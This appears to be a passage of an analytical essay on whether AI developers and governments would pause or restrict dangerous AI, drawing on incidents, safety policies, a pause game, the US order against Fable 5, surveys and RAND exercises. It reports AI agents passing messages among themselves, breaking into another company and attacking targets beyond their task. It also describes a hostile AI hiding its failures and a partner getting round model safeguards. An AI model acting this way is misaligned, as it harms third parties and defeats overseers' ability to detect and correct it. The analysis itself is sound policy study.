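The record better supports the claim that people choose innocent explanations. OpenAI's staff continued their hacking tests after both early warnings that agents were passing messages to one another. Their decisions were understandable, because passing messages in a test had not harmed anyone. The company stopped training only after agents had broken into another company. By then, the harm was reason enough to act without deciding whether the agents were hostile.

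This suggests that the later pauses are only limited evidence against the pessimistic argument. When an AI fails visibly, its developers have a reason to act even if they don't know its motives. A hostile AI that understood its situation would try to avoid such failures.

OpenAI had warning of the risks from GPT-6 Astra and released it with restrictions. On 1 September 2026 it placed the model in its highest category of hacking risk. Two days later it began giving customers access, but reserved the most powerful hacking abilities for a small group. On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute published results for a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, The Next Web reported. The model carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

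The public version had the filters on, which is a fair point in OpenAI's defense. But the filters limit what a model may do for its users, and the test suggests that the underlying model had become more than four times as likely to exceed its instructions in this way. OpenAI chose to contain the problem rather than keep the model off the market. Whether that was right depends on how well the restrictions work, which customers cannot check.

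### Promises that depend on rivals

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Promises like these matter most when keeping them is expensive. Several companies have since broken or weakened theirs.

Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a report on the model's safety, although it had promised to be open about its testing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to loosen its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises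 to remain more protective than the rival. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so the clause may be changed or dropped.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new version, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. A company with a large lead loses little by pausing, so the commitment no longer applies in a close race and remains only where it is easiest to keep.

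There is a reasonable case for both changes, because if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its customers, the world may be no safer. But several companies can reason this way at once, each citing the others as its reason to continue.

A small example shows when developers can escape this trap. Two developers each choose whether to pause for a year. If both pause, each gets 8, and if both carry on, each gets 5 because the risk is greater. If only one pauses, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. Each does best if both pause, but should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. Believable information that the rival will pause could therefore be enough to get both to pause.

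Now suppose that carrying on alone brings 10, because the winner takes most of the market. Each developer then does better by carrying on, whatever it expects the other to do, and information does not help. With a penalty of 4 for carrying on, a developer that carried on would get 6 if its rival paused and 1 if it did not, so pausing would be the better choice in both cases.

In the example with the larger prize, a company could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore mean their calls for a slowdown even though both have kept releasing models quickly. Such a company should want a rule that also binds its rivals, so how it responds when a legislature proposes one is better evidence of its sincerity than its statements.

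Events in 2026 also showed that a company's conduct can differ from its written promises. Six months after Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause, it halted some of its riskier training anyway, and three months later it delayed its flagship model. OpenAI stopped twice without waiting for its competitors. Competition did not prevent these companies from stopping for weeks. But nobody has tested whether one would stop for a year while a rival caught up, and Anthropic has said that it might not.

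Pessimism about competitors can also be self-fulfilling. In the first version of the example, each developer carries on only because it expects the other to. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* criticises people in AI safety for treating the difficulty of slowing down as a reason not to try, while they take on equally daunting technical problems with enthusiasm. In its view, it is far from obvious that slowing AI is much harder than building safe versions of potentially world-conquering machines before anyone builds dangerous ones. This is a good argument for attempting a slowdown, but it gives no particular reason to expect one.

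### The order against Fable 5

The most forceful restriction of a widely available AI in this period came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued an order in a private letter barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without the government's permission. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and it led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone.

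The government feared that people would misuse the model. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 for general use, with safeguards that stop it from answering certain questions about hacking and biology. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the government said that a trusted partner had found a way around those safeguards, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Amazon offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service and stood to lose from a suspension, so it is less likely to have reported the flaw for commercial advantage.

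Anthropic thought the danger was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few simple, already known software weaknesses, and it found that other public models could discover them without any such technique. It also pointed out that the American government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards, and none had found a universal method of defeating them.

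If Anthropic's description is accurate, the demonstration was weak evidence that a strike threshold had been met, because a model with either dangerous or trivial gaps in its safeguards could have produced it. The government did not publish its evidence and may have known more than it disclosed.

The Commerce Department eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June, allowing selected American companies and government agencies to use it, and lifted the rest on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the key was reassuring the White House that Anthropic would make its safeguards harder to get around. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. Neither side explained what had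 changed technically, so outsiders could not tell whether the models were safer or the government was just less worried.

The episode is strong evidence that governments will sometimes curb a useful AI before it does harm. Officials acted within days of the release, on contested evidence, against one of the most valuable private companies in the world. The effect also spread to a competitor, OpenAI, which at the government's request first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI warned that such oversight should not become the norm.

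But the order is weaker evidence of how a government would respond to a hostile AI. It was aimed at foreigners, and a hostile system would be just as dangerous in American hands. The restriction lasted 18 days, and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. The government was also already in conflict with the company. Ghaffary and Eastland note that Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, which had moved in March to label it a risk to military supply chains after contract negotiations failed. Officials may have feared the model and also welcomed a chance to pressure its maker.

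Export law is also poorly suited to this purpose. Its use raised legal questions about whether the government can control access to a model this way. A president who wanted to stop Americans from using a dangerous system would probably need some other power.

### What governments have refused to do

The same administration has repeatedly rejected a general slowdown. In September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its latest incident, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. His position is consistent with the order against Fable 5 if the aim in both cases was American advantage, because limiting foreigners' access to one model does not slow the country down as limiting training might.

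Three days later he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary agreement. The companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of their boards to oversee safety. The agreement is not legally binding, so a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment. By the logic of the two-developer example, honest auditors could help if each company mainly needs reassurance that the others are being careful, but they would do little if the first company to build a much stronger model can expect to take most of the market.

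The European Union has the clearest legal power to act early. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to examine general-purpose models and require developers to reduce serious risks to the public. If necessary, the Commission can order a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, even if the model has not yet caused a disaster. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, so there is little experience of how the Commission would use them.

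A European order would leave the developer free to train and sell the model elsewhere. It would protect Europeans from some kinds of misuse, but not from a hostile system that escaped from a data centre outside Europe. It could still influence a developer that did not want to lose European customers, especially if other governments followed. Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 shows that a European regulator will block a popular service when it thinks the law requires it. But that dispute was about personal data, and OpenAI had a fairly simple way to satisfy the regulator, whereas nobody knows how a developer would prove that its model had no hidden aims.

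### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that voters would accept more caution than their governments have shown. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology and security research group, surveyed more than 3,000 American adults. 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% wanted to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 Americans. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

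The institute has its own position on the issue, so its wording should be treated with some caution, but Gallup found a similar preference. A larger problem is that both surveys asked about AI in general. People give up nothing by telling an interviewer that development should slow down, but they object to losing a tool they use every day, as users did when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. The surveys are therefore better evidence of support for pausing new models than for withdrawing existing ones. Both also predate the events of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

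General support also has to give politicians a reason to act. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two ways this might happen. In one, people angry about various harms from AI form a coalition that wins stricter rules and makes supporting the industry politically damaging. In the other, the danger to human survival becomes so obvious that the government "wakes up" and considers ambitious measures, such as a treaty with China.

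Job losses or a wave of hacking would be enough to bring the coalition together without proof that an AI is hostile, so it could produce restrictions before the worst danger was clear. But rules designed for those harms might do little to protect against an AI with hidden aims. A government that recognized the danger of extinction would choose better-targeted measures, but probably only after a frightening event, when it might be too late.

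### What officials chose in crisis exercises

Exercises offer some evidence about decisions that governments have not yet faced. RAND runs a series called "Day After AGI", in which participants play senior American officials during an imagined crisis over artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Girven, writing for RAND's team, reports that the team had held 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play across all participants.

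RAND ran the scenario about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents four times, beginning in the spring of 2025. Its figures add up to 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials (seven of them senior) and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had nine junior analysts among its twelve players.

When the exercise began, the attack had already killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and players did not know who was responsible. They favoured steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as defending vital infrastructure better and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Uncertainty about further attacks made them more willing to take preventive action, even if it was disruptive. Every group wanted to shut down infected machines, but players doubted that the government could do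 this selectively. They did not know which systems were most at risk or how a shutdown would affect the economy.

After learning that AI agents acting on their own were behind the deadly attack, all four groups wanted to strike back and to work with China. Their ideas for striking back ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic weapons. Yet at least some players in every group also wanted plans to keep AI research going during the attack, because they expected to need AI for defence.

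The exercise suggests that officials would accept disruption once people had died, but it provides little evidence about whether they would act beforehand. RAND thinks American policy on advanced AI is more likely to develop in response to crises than through rules made in advance.

Another scenario, "Two Moonshots", comes closer to a decision made before any harm. Players learn that China is starting a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year. Later, an American company claims to have built it already and asks the government for support. RAND ran this scenario six times. Players who most feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's, while those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

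Players often proposed more investment, looser energy regulations or giving companies access to secret government data. Those who thought the first country to build such an AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act fastest, even if that meant bypassing normal procedures. Their fear of a rival therefore pushed them to take more risk with their own country's AI, as the pessimistic argument predicts. But the scenario opens with a Chinese challenge, which may have made the race seem more urgent than the safety of the technology.

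In both scenarios, the players had nothing of their own to lose, such as revenue, votes or a tool their department relied on. RAND designed the exercises to help governments prepare rather than to predict what they would do. A closer test of the pessimistic argument would give players a profitable AI that their own offices used, a few worrying test results with plausible innocent explanations, and a rival about to release something similar. Repeating it with different evidence and different potential losses would show which did more to change the players' decisions.
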